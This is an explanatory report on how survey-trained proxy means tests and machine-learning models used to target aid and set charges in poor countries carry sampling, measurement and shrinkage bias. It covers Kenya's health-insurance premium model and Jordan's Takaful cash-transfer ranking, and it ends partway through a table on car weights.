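# Unrepresentative training data and measurement bias in machine learning for development targeting

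## How survey data become a targeting model, and where bias enters

Targeting, in social policy, means choosing which people, households or places receive a benefit or pay a charge. Most wealthy countries use household income records to do this. Poorer countries lack such records for most of their population, so governments and aid agencies estimate who is poor using a statistical model trained on a survey of thousands of households. The most familiar model is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption or income from its possessions, housing and members. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Newer systems use mobile phone records or satellite images and more flexible machine-learning methods, but they are also trained on survey data.

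The examples a model learns from, called the training data, can have faults that a larger sample does not fix. There may be a sampling gap, meaning that a group is missing from the data or makes up a smaller share of it than of the population to which officials apply the model. The recorded values may also carry measurement bias, an error that leans in one direction or differs between groups and so does not average out.

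### Why governments cannot observe income

Governments in low-income countries typically do not observe income for the vast majority of people, because much work is informal and many families eat what they grow (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*). Only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years.

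Asking people their income does not solve the problem, for reasons that two World Bank economists, Grosh and Baker, gave in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs* (1995). Applicants have a reason to understate their income, and officials have little to check it against because payrolls and tax returns cover a small share of the population, and the rich more often than the poor. Even honestly reported income usually leaves out home-grown crops and the value of living in one's own house, and it varies by season. Simple income tests therefore tended to become formalities. In Belize, hospital clerks who were supposed to set fees on a sliding scale put nearly every patient into one very low income category, using thresholds that nobody had raised since 1967.

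Chile had found a way around this in 1980. Social workers filled in a form, the Ficha CAS, about a household's location, housing, schooling and work, and the resulting score determined who received cash transfers and subsidies for water and housing. Meanwhile, academic economists had begun using regression to derive such scores from survey data, for instance in Côte d'Ivoire in 1989. Grosh and Baker combined the two approaches. They simulated proxy means tests on surveys from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru, and counted how often the formula would select the wrong people.

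### From survey to decision

The procedure has changed little since, and it has six steps.

1. Survey a sample. A statistical office interviews households, often between 2,000 and 10,000 of them, drawn to represent the country.
2. Measure an outcome for each household. This is the label, the value that the model will learn to predict. It is usually consumption per head: what the household bought, plus the value of the food it grew or received as gifts and of the housing and durable goods it used. Analysts prefer consumption to income because people have less reason to hide it and because it fluctuates less.
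3. Attach predictors. For the same households the survey records things that an official could check later, such as the type of wall, the number of children or a refrigerator. Each is a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what one wants to know.
4. Fit a model. The classic choice is ordinary least squares regression, which gives each predictor a weight, and picks the weights that make the squared gaps between predicted and recorded consumption as small as possible in total. Analysts commonly use the logarithm of consumption, so that a few rich households do not dominate the fit.
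5. Predict for everyone else. Interviewers visit the remaining households, or applicants fill in a form, and a computer multiplies each answer by its weight and adds up the results.
6. Apply a rule. Officials may accept everybody whose prediction falls below a line, or fill a fixed number of places from the bottom up, or charge each household in proportion to its predicted income, as Kenya does for health insurance.

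Analysts usually judge the fit by R², the share of the variation in the label that the model explains. In Jamaica, Grosh and Baker obtained an R² of 0.11 with location alone, which rose to 0.21 when they added housing, 0.36 with family characteristics and 0.41 with durable goods. Kidd and Wylde (2011), in *Targeting the Poorest*, a critical study for the Australian aid agency, obtained 0.37 in Indonesia, 0.44 in Rwanda, 0.56 in Bangladesh and 0.57 in Sri Lanka. The formula therefore typically fails to explain around half of the variation in consumption between households.

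Machine learning's more flexible methods can predict better, but the gains in targeting are often modest and vary from place to place, as *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) notes in its review of the evidence. The World Bank handbook *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022) describes "big data" targeting as a poverty map or a proxy means test with different variables or algorithms. That is a fair description of the phone-based selection of cash recipients in Togo and of satellite wealth maps. Both go through the same six steps, and bias can enter them at the same points.

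### Four points where bias enters

Bias can come from who is in the sample, what the label measures, what the predictors stand for, and how old the data are.

Kidd and Wylde report that household surveys tend to miss the very rich, the very poor, and people who live away for part of the year, such as migrants and children at boarding school. Telephone surveys miss everyone without a phone. The usual remedy is reweighting, or counting under-represented respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. This works only if the people the survey reached resemble those it missed. For example, if interviewers reached too few households without piped water, but the ones they reached were typical, counting each of them two or three times restores the right averages and makes the model fit such households more closely.

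The case is different when household characteristics predict consumption differently in the missing group. Grosh and Baker observed that in towns a household without water and sewerage connections is probably poor, while in the countryside even fairly wealthy families may lack them. In an invented example, rural families consume 80 on average without piped water and 100 with it, while urban families consume 50 and 100. A model trained only on rural interviews will predict 80 for a slum family without piped water that consumes 50. Reweighting the rural interviews cannot correct this, because they all reflect the rural pattern, so slum families have to be interviewed. If the sample already includes a few slum families, giving them more weight moves a single formula towards the urban pattern and away from the rural one, so separate urban and rural formulas may be better.

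Using separate formulas for urban and rural areas does not always improve targeting, so the benefit has to be tested. When Grosh and Baker fitted separate formulas in Jamaica, the share of eligible people who were missed rose from 41.0 to 49.8 per cent, while the share of beneficiaries who were ineligible fell from 34.2 to 31.8 per cent. The effect on poverty hardly changed, and they judged the extra administration not worth it.

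The label, often called "ground truth", depends on measurement choices. Kidd and Wylde describe a family of two adults and four children who consume $1,200 a year in a country with a poverty line of $250 a head. Dividing by six gives $200 a head, so the family is poor. Counting each child as half an adult, on the assumption that children need less, gives $300 a head, so the family is not poor. Neither answer is the correct one, but switching between the two conventions changed the treatment of 8 to 12 per cent of the target households in Rwanda and Indonesia, and of more than 16 per cent in Bangladesh.

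Reporting errors add to this. Random errors make the model less precise without biasing it, while the effect of non-random errors depends on the rule in step 6. CERDI's *A very poor means test?* finds that non-random errors in recorded consumption raise targeting errors by 10 to 34 per cent when eligibility depends on a fixed line of $1.25 a day, but make little difference when a programme takes the poorest 30 per cent, because they change households' recorded consumption more than their ranking. Sometimes the label is itself a proxy. Aiken and colleagues could not measure consumption over the phone in Togo, so they trained their model on a proxy means test score that captured about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

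A predictor causes bias when it means different things for different people. Many proxy means tests ask whether a household owns animals but not how many, so one cow counts as much as a hundred. Grosh and colleagues warn that a petty trader may look well-off in digital payment data if the model treats her purchases of stock as household spending. In phone records, one person may have several SIM cards, while in very poor places several households share a phone. A predictor's meaning can also change over time. In Lima in 1990, 90 per cent of the population had electricity and about 70 per cent had water and sewerage, but after an economic crisis these services worked badly, and having a connection indicated little about how a family lived. Grosh and Baker suspected that it would have been better to ask about hours of service per day.

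The same crisis made educated people poor, which a formula from earlier years would have missed because it gave schooling a high weight. Old data generally cause this problem because incomes change faster than housing or education. A family that loses its earnings keeps the same score because it still has the same house. For this reason, Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017), in *Exclusion by design*, count infrequent surveys among the method's main defects. Phone records change faster than houses, but models built on them also become outdated. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that the share of selected people who were truly poor dropped by 10 to 14 per cent when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, which nearly eliminated the advantage over choosing the poorest districts.

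### Counting the errors

A targeting method can fail by leaving out people the programme is meant for or by including people it isn't meant for. For example, suppose a programme has 20 places, meant for the poorest 20 of 100 households. The numbers below are invented but close to what Kidd and Wylde found for Bangladesh.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the poorest 20 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
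| Not among the poorest 20 | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Exclusion error is the share of eligible households that the method leaves out, here 9 of 20, or 45 per cent. Inclusion error concerns the nine ineligible households in the second row that received a place, but sources divide this number by different totals. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, divides by the number of households selected, which gives 9 of 20, or 45 per cent. Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, a journalistic investigation, divides by the number of non-poor households, which gives 9 of 80, or 11 per cent.

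Exclusion error also rises mechanically when a programme is small. If 40 of 100 households are poor and there is money for 20, even officials with perfect knowledge would leave out half of the poor. Kidd and Wylde separate this effect of the budget from the model's errors by defining the eligible as the poorest 10 per cent when a programme covers 10 per cent, the poorest 20 per cent when it covers 20, and so on. Exclusion error and inclusion error (as a share of those selected) are then equal by construction. Both still rise as coverage falls. At 30, 20 and 10 per cent coverage, they are 35, 46 and 61 per cent in Bangladesh, and 43, 55 and 71 per cent in Indonesia.

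Part of that increase is arithmetic, because even a lottery misses a larger share of the poorest when there are fewer places. Among 100 households, a lottery for 20 places would miss 80 per cent of the poorest 20, and a lottery for 10 places would miss 90 per cent of the poorest 10. The Bangladeshi formula improves on chance by 34 percentage points at the higher coverage but by 29 at the lower, so the model also gets somewhat worse. It cannot distinguish between households in a band around any cut-off, and when the target group is small, most of the group lies inside that band.

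Officials can trade exclusion error for inclusion error by moving the cut-off. When Grosh and Baker raised the Jamaican cut-off from the 30th to the 40th percentile of consumption, exclusion error fell from 41 to a little over 30 per cent, but the share of beneficiaries who were ineligible rose from 34 to just under 40 per cent. Half of the people whom their original formula wrongly excluded were in the tenth of the population just below the line, where a mistake does less harm, while 17 per cent were in the poorest tenth.

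An error rate also depends on which people the analysts test. Grosh and Baker's exclusion error fell to 13 per cent when they fitted and tested the formula on only the poorer half of Jamaicans. That figure suits a programme for which better-off people do not apply, which they suggested might happen. It is not comparable with the 41 per cent, because the test contained no rich households to screen out. Survey data can also show an exclusion error when nobody has turned a family away. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives the example of a family that loses its income a few days before a survey and has not yet applied for help.

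### Why the poorest look richer than they are

Least squares shrinks predictions toward the mean, so a regression overestimates the consumption of the poorest and underestimates that of the richest, even with a perfect sample, accurate labels and recent data.

Write y for a household's recorded value, ŷ for the model's prediction and e for the difference, so that y = ŷ + e. When the model has an intercept, least squares leaves errors that average zero and have no correlation with the predictions. (If there were any correlation, stretching or squeezing the predictions would reduce the squared errors further, and the fit would not be the best one.) It follows that

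Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ + e) = Var(ŷ).

Now regress the predictions on the recorded values. The slope of that line is

Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R².

The last step follows from the definition of R². So in the training sample, a household's prediction lies on average only a fraction R² of the way from the mean to the household's recorded value.

A model of log consumption with an R² of 0.5 places a household, on average, at half its true distance from the mean on the log scale. That mean corresponds to the geometric mean of consumption, which can stand for the typical household. A household that consumes half the typical amount lies ln 0.5 = −0.69 from the mean, so the model places it at −0.35 on average and predicts exp(−0.35), or 71 per cent, of the typical amount. A charge proportional to predicted consumption is then about 1.4 times what it should be. It is twice what it should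 be for a household at a quarter of the typical amount, and about 0.7 times for one at twice the typical amount. With an R² of 0.3, the household at half the typical amount pays 1.6 times the correct charge, and with 0.6 it pays 1.3 times.

The relation is exact for a linear least-squares fit on the training sample but only approximate for new households. It also concerns recorded consumption, which can differ from actual consumption. Random survey errors lower R² too, so part of the apparent overestimate reflects households whose consumption interviewers recorded as lower than it was.

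Shrinkage is easy to overlook because a common check, which groups households by their predicted consumption, does not reveal it. Among households predicted to consume 71 per cent of the typical amount, recorded log consumption averages out at that level. The bias appears only when one groups households by what they actually consume.

*Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021) calls the narrower spread of predictions "mechanically true for linear regression models" and also finds it in deep learning models. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, give the example of a place that looks from above as if it should score 80 on a wealth index. If the training data contain one such example and thousands near 70, a prediction closer to 70 keeps expected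 squared error low.

When eligibility depends on a fixed poverty line, shrinkage in the predictions excludes poor households. If log consumption is normally distributed, R² is 0.5 and 20 per cent of households are below the line, only about 12 per cent will be predicted to be below it. In Grosh and Baker's location-only model for Jamaica, predicted consumption was above the cut-off in every area, so nobody was classified as poor. The shape of the distribution also matters, and their full model put 18 per cent of people below a line meant for the poorest 10 per cent. In Africa, the expected pattern of exclusion seems to hold. VoxEU's *Informational constraints on antipoverty programmes* reports that proxy means tests there can usually at least halve the inclusion error rate, but that they exclude many of the poor. Yamin cites an average exclusion error of about 72 per cent for a basic test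 across nine countries.

### Levels and rankings

Because shrinkage is regular, analysts can partly undo it through recalibration, which means adjusting a finished model's predictions so that their averages match measured values. Pettersson and colleagues write the prediction as k times the truth plus a constant m, estimate both numbers on surveyed households kept out of training, then subtract m from each prediction and divide by k. In the example above, where k is 0.5, this lowers the average prediction for a household at half the typical amount from 71 to 50 per cent of typical.

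Dividing by k also magnifies the random part of each prediction. For a least-squares model, the average squared error grows by a factor of 1/R², so it doubles when R² is 0.5. Poor households as a group then pay the right amount, but individual households may be further from it than before.

Applying the same subtraction and division to every household's prediction can correct a premium or the number of people below a fixed line, but it doesn't change how the households rank. A programme that fills a fixed number of places, starting with the lowest predictions, will therefore select the same households as before.

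Adjusting predictions separately for each group can change which households are selected. Suppose a rural household has a predicted wealth score of 60 and an urban one 55, but measured values show that rural predictions are on average 10 too high and urban ones 10 too low. Correction puts the rural household at 50 and the urban one at 65, so if only one can receive aid, it now goes to the rural household. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) tested this method with wealth maps. Adjusting urban and rural averages separately moved simulated aid towards rural regions, often bringing it closer to the allocation that measured wealth would have produced, though in Mexico the shift went too far. The method also requires officials to know which places are urban wherever they use the map.

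Another way to change who is chosen is to account for the uncertainty of each prediction. The usual rule treats every estimate as exact. Yamin's alternative moves each household's estimated shortfall towards what is plausible given the whole population, with larger adjustments for less precise estimates. In simulations using surveys from nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule, with the same regression predictions and budget ceiling. Yamin scored each rule by the squared distance between households' incomes after the transfer and the poverty line. On this measure, the alternative achieved 24.5 per cent of the improvement that perfect knowledge of consumption would bring, compared with 14.6 per cent for the usual rule. Keeping the usual rule but replacing the regression with a flexible machine-learning model achieved 20.7 per cent.

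## Kenya: predicting household income to set health insurance premiums

Governments usually use proxy means tests to decide who receives a benefit, but the Kenyan government uses one to set what each household pays for public health insurance. Even a moderate overestimate of a household's income therefore costs the family money every month.

The Social Health Authority took over public health insurance from the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024. The old fund deducted contributions from salaries, and informal workers could join voluntarily for a flat KSh 500 a month. Registration is now compulsory, and each household owes 2.75 per cent of its income, with a minimum of KSh 300 (about $2.30) a month. Employers deduct the money from salaries. But about 83 per cent of workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records, according to *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami,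 Kirigia and colleagues, 2026), a joint investigation by the newsrooms Africa Uncensored and Lighthouse Reports with The Guardian. The authority estimates these workers' income from an online questionnaire, which many of them fill in with help from health volunteers.

### The model and its reconstruction

The government published the formula in the Kenya Gazette in March 2024 but did not name the variables. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored requested the formula, variables and weights. When it received no response, the newsroom complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered the authority to reply. In November 2025 the authority disclosed the formula, the list of variables and the training survey, but not the weights.

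According to Lighthouse Reports' account of the audit, the model uses 43 variables, including the sex of the household head and the roofing material. It consists of two ordinary least squares regressions, one for urban households and one for rural households, so an extra room can have a different weight in each. The label is the logarithm of consumption per head in the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covered 17,000 households.

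The law bases premiums on income, but the model is trained to predict consumption. A farmer may therefore owe a cash premium on maize that the family grew and ate. Better-off households often save part of their income, and a premium based on consumption misses that part even when the prediction is perfect.

To rebuild the model, the journalists obtained the survey data from the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics and matched the authority's variables to the survey questions. They fitted separate regressions for urban and rural households, using 80 per cent of each group. They then predicted consumption for the remaining 20 per cent and compared the predictions with the survey's figures. Academics at Kent, Georgetown and Delft reviewed the replication, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

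### Who pays too much

The rebuilt model had an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, which is respectable for this method. The four countries that Kidd and Wylde examined ranged from 0.37 to 0.57. Yet the model overpredicted consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for only 16 per cent. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60 per cent of the richest.

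This is shrinkage toward the mean, and the R² values give a rough idea of its size. By the relation derived in the previous section, a rural household that consumes half the typical rural amount would pay on average about 1.45 times the correct premium, and an urban household at half the typical urban amount about 1.3 times. At a quarter of the typical amount, the multiples are about 2.1 and 1.6. Some of these errors don't change what a household pays, because the minimum premium is KSh 300 a month, or 2.75 per cent of KSh 10,900. An overestimate raises the premium only if the predicted income is above KSh 10,900 a month.

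Two households in the survey show how this happens. In Murang'a County, an elderly farmer and his wife live in a modest house of brick and iron sheets, drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. The model would set their premium at more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio, and because he completed a year of vocational school. In Meru County, a young farmhand who lives alone in a rented home says she eats less than she would like. The model estimates her income at nearly twice its actual level, in part because she has electricity and finished high school.

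The journalists also counted exclusion errors. The model placed 39 per cent of households in the poorest 40 per cent above that group, and more than half of those in the poorest quarter above theirs. Random selection would have missed 60 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second, so the model does better than chance, but it is least reliable for the poorest households, which an overcharge hurts most.

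The model was more likely to misclassify poor households as non-poor if they had electricity, were made up mostly of women, were in better-off counties or had a head who had finished secondary school. These characteristics are all associated with lower poverty in the survey, so poor households that have them are more likely to be charged too much. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the education variables may capture what a person could earn, but people have to pay premiums out of what they earn now.

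Gaps like these do not show that the survey missed anybody, because they can arise even with a perfect survey. Suppose that 60 of 100 households without electricity are poor, as are 10 of 100 households with it. A model using only electricity access to predict poverty would classify every household in the first group as poor and every household in the second as non-poor. It would therefore miss all 10 poor households with electricity and none of the 60 without it.

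The rebuilt model may differ from the real one because the authority withheld the weights and may clean its data or adjust predictions in ways it did not disclose. Lighthouse Reports found similar R² values in a working paper that used the same survey and that an early developer of the tool co-wrote. This appears to be *Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025), which the publisher withdrew at the authors' request in May 2026. According to its abstract, the paper used the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and reached an exclusion error of 25.9 per cent for the poorest 40 per cent. That is well below the journalists' 39 per cent, but a withdrawn paper is weak evidence for or against the reconstruction.

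### The consultants' warning and their remedy

The authority had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model. In their final report, delivered at the end of September 2024, days before the rollout, the consultants warned that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They wrote that the training survey had too many middle-income households and very few from "poverty pockets". The survey data was also out of date, because interviewers had gathered it in 2020 and Kenyans had gone through several economic shocks since then.

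Lighthouse Reports, by contrast, describes the survey as representative. Both descriptions can be true, because a national sample may have the right averages and still include only a handful of families from any one slum. A regression fitted to such a sample has little data on how slum families differ.

No newer training data existed, so IDinsight recommended "focusing on risk management in the short term" and giving people a way to contest their premiums. It also redesigned the model to work in two steps. First, a logistic regression sorts households into low, middle and high income tiers by estimating the probability that a household belongs to a given tier. A separate model for each tier then places the household in a narrower income band. The consultants removed some asset and demographic variables from the first step.

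Fixed rules then override some of the predictions. For example, they place a household whose head is retired, a housewife or out of work in the income band of KSh 5,000 to 10,000 a month. Since 2.75 per cent of KSh 10,000 is KSh 275, the household is in effect charged the minimum premium. The rule protects families who have lost their earnings but still own a good house, though it also gives wealthy pensioners the minimum premium.

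IDinsight used its own survey to estimate that the changes improved predictions for low-income households by 7 per cent. According to The Elephant's republished version of the investigation, IDinsight called the overall gain "slight" in its report and did not guarantee an improvement at launch. The consultants could not provide accuracy figures for the new model because they lacked current national data.

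The journalists programmed the proposed changes and tested them on the 2021 survey, and the results got worse. The share of households placed in the correct band, apparently counting only those on low incomes, fell from 54 per cent with the original regressions to 47 per cent with the two-step model. That model would have significantly overcharged more than half of poor households, billing some KSh 800 or more when they should have paid KSh 300.

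These results do not directly contradict each other, because the two teams tested different households. Rules meant to identify people who had become poor since 2020 may well help in a 2024 survey and do little in an older one. But the 7 per cent gain is hard to interpret without the model's earlier accuracy. If the model had previously been right for 40 per cent of low-income households, the new figure could be about 43 or 47 per cent, depending on whether IDinsight meant a relative gain or percentage points.

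The design probably explains part of the deterioration. If the first step puts a poor household in the middle tier, the second step can only choose among that tier's bands, so it cannot correct the mistake. Removing assets from the first step also discards information that helps distinguish poor households from the rest.

It is unclear whether the authority ever used the two-step model. IDinsight delivered the code to the Ministry of Health by the end of September 2024, but in November 2025 the authority told the journalists it was still using the original method.

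### What a test on the same survey cannot detect

The journalists trained and tested their model on the survey that IDinsight had criticised. If interviewers reached few families in poverty pockets, those families are equally scarce in the training and test data, so the model's errors on them hardly affect the result. The audit can therefore detect shrinkage, which appears in any sample that includes both poor and rich households, but it cannot detect the undersampling of poverty pockets.

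As a hypothetical example, suppose slum families are 20 per cent of Kenya's poor households but only 5 per cent of the poor households in the survey, and the model misses 80 per cent of them and 37 per cent of the other poor. A test on the survey would show an exclusion error of 39 per cent, while the true figure would be 46 per cent.

For the same reason, the audit cannot measure the effect of the economic shocks after 2020, or of people answering the questions themselves, online, with money at stake. The authority says it tries to take the answers from government databases instead. Some households that the survey recorded as the poorest will also have consumed more than they reported, so the 80 per cent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat.

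In Embakasi, an area on the eastern edge of Nairobi that the survey may have covered poorly, a health volunteer who registers hawkers, day labourers and unemployed people told the journalists that most of them get a premium of KSh 650 a month. At 2.75 per cent, that implies a monthly household income of about KSh 23,600. Her anecdotal account suggests that the model overestimates incomes there, but nobody measured what these families consume. To find the sampling gap, the authority would have to measure consumption in a fresh sample of poor settlements and compare the results with the premiums it charges.

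### Why overcharging the poor seemed acceptable

David Khaoya, co-author of the withdrawn paper, worked on the tool in 2023 as a health economist at Palladium, a consultancy with funding from the US aid agency. He told Mukami and colleagues that the designers knew the tool misjudged both rich and poor people and had to choose which errors to limit. He said the government prioritized assessing the rich correctly, even if more poor people paid too much. He reasoned that poor people who are charged too much have a reason to appeal, while rich people who are charged too little will never point out the mistake.

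The argument depends on a working appeals process. However, *Jua Kali Kenyans paying Sh600 to SHA* (Muchangi, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the authority typically did not consider appeals against premiums below KSh 1,000. The average premium for informal households was then about KSh 600. A family billed KSh 650 instead of the KSh 300 it owed would be charged more than double, but its premium would typically be too low to appeal. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, appealed through an automated line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

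People who are ill or injured also have little time to appeal. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living near Nairobi's Dandora dump, registered only after she badly broke her leg in a fall. The hospital told her to pay KSh 7,800, a year of premiums at KSh 650 a month. Her friends raised less than half, and the hospital sent her home and operated a week later. She has not been able to afford the premiums or the aftercare since.

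Khaoya's account is a better explanation of why the government tolerated the pattern than of how it arose. Least squares penalises overestimates and underestimates of log consumption equally, and shrinkage leads to overcharging even if nobody wants it. There was also pressure to raise revenue. An engineer who helped build the model told the journalists that after seeing early revenue figures, the government asked whether the tool could have "a higher yield".

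### Other ways to correct the predictions

Designers can also build the opposite preference into a model. Quantile regression predicts the value below which a chosen share of similar households fall, whereas ordinary regression predicts their average. If y is the recorded value, q the prediction and τ the chosen share, the penalty for each household is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

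With τ set at 0.2, the loss function penalises overestimating a household's consumption four times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount, so the model tends to predict that people are poor.

Tests in nine African countries support this approach, at least for choosing who receives money. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) found that quantile regression generally did better there than standard proxy means tests. But in an earlier version of the study (Brown and Ravallion, *A Poor Means Test?*), none of the methods brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its initial level, even with a budget that would have ended poverty if officials had known everybody's consumption. Another option is Yamin's adjustment for uncertainty, which keeps the ordinary regression.

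Quantile regression may achieve less for premiums than these results suggest. Suppose log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.7, the model has an R² of 0.5, and the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for all households. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.49, and their 20th percentile is 0.84 × 0.49, or about 0.42, below zero. Quantile regression with τ at 0.2 therefore lowers every prediction of log consumption by about 0.42, which cuts every premium by 34 per cent (ignoring the minimum).

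| Household's true consumption | Premium as a multiple of the correct one, least squares | The same, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the typical amount | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Half the typical amount | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| The typical amount | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Twice the typical amount | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Premiums fall for all households, not just the poor, and the authority loses a third of its revenue. Raising the contribution rate to recover the money would return every premium to its old level. Quantile regression can do better than this when it changes premiums relative to one another. That happens when the errors are more widely spread for some households than for others, or when a characteristic such as schooling predicts consumption differently at the bottom of the distribution.

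Recalibration would address the overcharge more directly but make the errors for individual families larger. The authority's disclosed formula does not include this step.

Neighbours or local officials could also check the results. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026) reports that Kenyan officials and other stakeholders, in interviews and a workshop, worried that the authority's test would exclude poor people, invite manipulation and ignore local ideas of poverty. A related policy brief, KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, suggests combining a standard proxy means test with community verification.

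Local people can spot families whose income the model has predicted wrongly, but relying on them gives local leaders influence over the outcome. In 2020 and 2021, an earlier Kenyan scheme offered free insurance to poor households, and counties relied on volunteers and village elders to find them. It enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48 per cent completed biometric registration, and some politicians used the lists to reward supporters.

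### The authority's defence

The authority responded within days of the investigation's publication in May 2026, arguing that the old system had been far more unfair. According to its statement, as reported by Nairobi Leo, an informal worker earning KSh 10,000 a month had to pay KSh 500, or 5 per cent, while someone earning KSh 1 million paid KSh 1,700, or 0.17 per cent.

The comparison describes the rules fairly. Under the new rules, the poorer worker should pay the minimum of KSh 300, or 3 per cent of income. But the premium is based on predicted household income, and if the model predicts more than about KSh 18,200, the worker will pay more than the old flat fee.

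The authority also published the distribution of premiums among informal households (Bosire, *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*; Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). The last column below adds the monthly household income at which a rate of 2.75 per cent would produce each premium.

| Monthly premium (KSh) | Share of informal households | Corresponding income (KSh) |
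|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | up to 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | 18,200–30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | 36,400–127,200 |
| above 3,500 | 0.4% | above 127,300 |

The authority stressed that 92 per cent of these households have premiums of KSh 850 or less, and took this as evidence that the tool protects people on low incomes. However, the figures show only what the model predicted, not how many of the households in the second row belong in the first. One would also expect a model that shrinks its predictions to produce premiums bunched in the lower middle, with very few high ones. By the same figures, more than half of informal households have a premium above the old flat fee of KSh 500.

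A stronger point in the authority's favour is that it groups households into bands and charges every household the lowest rate in its band. The journalists' main reconstruction did not include this discount, so actual premiums may be lower than their results imply. The discount is largest for households near the top of a band. Rich households also benefit, and a family that belongs in the lowest band but is placed in the next one still pays too much.

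The state also pays the full premium for households that the social protection department has identified as destitute, which protects them from the model's errors. Other households can pay in instalments. The authority acknowledged that no data system is flawless, promised faster appeals and said that some of the criticism concerned parts of the model still under development. If it meant the two-step model, that would be consistent with its November 2025 statement that it was using the original method.

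### The High Court ruling and its aftermath

By then a court had already ordered changes. Senator Okiya Omtatah and two activists had petitioned in September 2024 to stop the launch of the Social Health Insurance Fund, which collects the premiums. On 19 March 2026 (People Daily, *High Court rules SHIF is legal but points out rollout irregularities*, 2026), Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled that the rollout had violated the constitutional rights to health and dignity. The government had launched the scheme before its systems were ready, and hospitals had turned patients away.

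The judge let the scheme continue because more than 18 million people had already enrolled. He gave the government 90 days, until mid-June, to file a plan that included fair and effective means testing for informal workers, and required quarterly progress reports for a year, according to Gitonga (2026), in *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*. The judge made no finding on the model's accuracy. The judgment came some weeks before the audit appeared and upheld the fund's main regulations, according to Capital FM's *What the High Court ruling on SHIF and IHITS means for Kenyans*.

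It is unclear whether the government filed the plan on time or changed the model. In late November 2026, eight months after the ruling, the arrangement looked much the same from the outside. *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, describes a questionnaire about housing, services and household composition that is used to estimate income. The premium is 2.75 per cent of that estimate, with a minimum of KSh 300.

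The authority's report for the period to 31 March 2026 counted 12.6 million informal and 4.2 million salaried principal members, but only 4.78 million active contributors. If all the salaried members paid, about 0.6 million informal members did, or 5 per cent. The informal share would be higher if some salaried members had fallen behind. Overcharging may be one reason people don't pay, but it cannot be the only one. Under the old fund, which charged informal workers a flat fee and made no predictions, about 80 per cent of the members who owed KSh 500 failed to pay it every month.

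## Jordan: ranking families for cash assistance by 57 indicators

The Jordanian government pays monthly cash to about 200,000 families through the Unified Cash Transfer programme, better known by its earlier name, Takaful. The National Aid Fund runs the programme and predicts applicants' incomes with a proxy means test, as Kenya's health authority does. But the Fund draws most of its data from the records of more than thirty government agencies, so its information on cars and businesses depends less on what families report. Even an accurate record can be a poor sign of how a family lives. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes families who believe they lost their place because they owned an old car or a failing shop.

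### From application to payment

To be eligible, a family must live below the official poverty line, and its head must be a Jordanian citizen who does not work for the state or the army. The fund ranks eligible families by estimated income, which it says it calculates from 57 weighted indicators, and pays the poorest first until the places run out. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Payments range from 40 dinars (about $56) a month for a person living alone to 100 dinars for a family of five or more.

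The fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators or their weights, which it called internal and "constantly changing". Two researchers who worked with the fund have since published a version. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, print the weights along with eleven rules that exclude a family outright, for example if it employs a maid. Their table has 44 weights, not 57, and they do not explain the difference. They also give the score by which the fund ranks families:

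score = (predicted or reported household income, whichever is higher) / household size

In 2022 the fund accepted families with a score below 119.2 dinars per person a month. It had planned a limit of 123 dinars but lowered it, partly because it lacked money.

The weights come from a 2017/18 household expenditure survey, when the poverty rate was about 16 per cent. By early 2022 it had risen to 24 per cent. Janz and Nimeh do not state the scale of the weights, but models of this kind usually predict the logarithm of spending, and the size of the weights is consistent with that. If so, a weight of w multiplies a family's predicted spending by exp(w). The percentages below depend on this assumption.

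### Cars

A car less than five years old disqualifies a family. An older car raises its predicted income by an amount that depends on the car's age. For a family with one car that is a years old, the printed weights add up to

0.4368 + 0.27 − 0.0307a + 0.0004a².

| Age of car | Sum of weights | Predicted spending compared with no car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.44 | 55% higher |
| 20 years | 0.25 | 29% higher |
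| 40 years | 0.12 | 13% higher |

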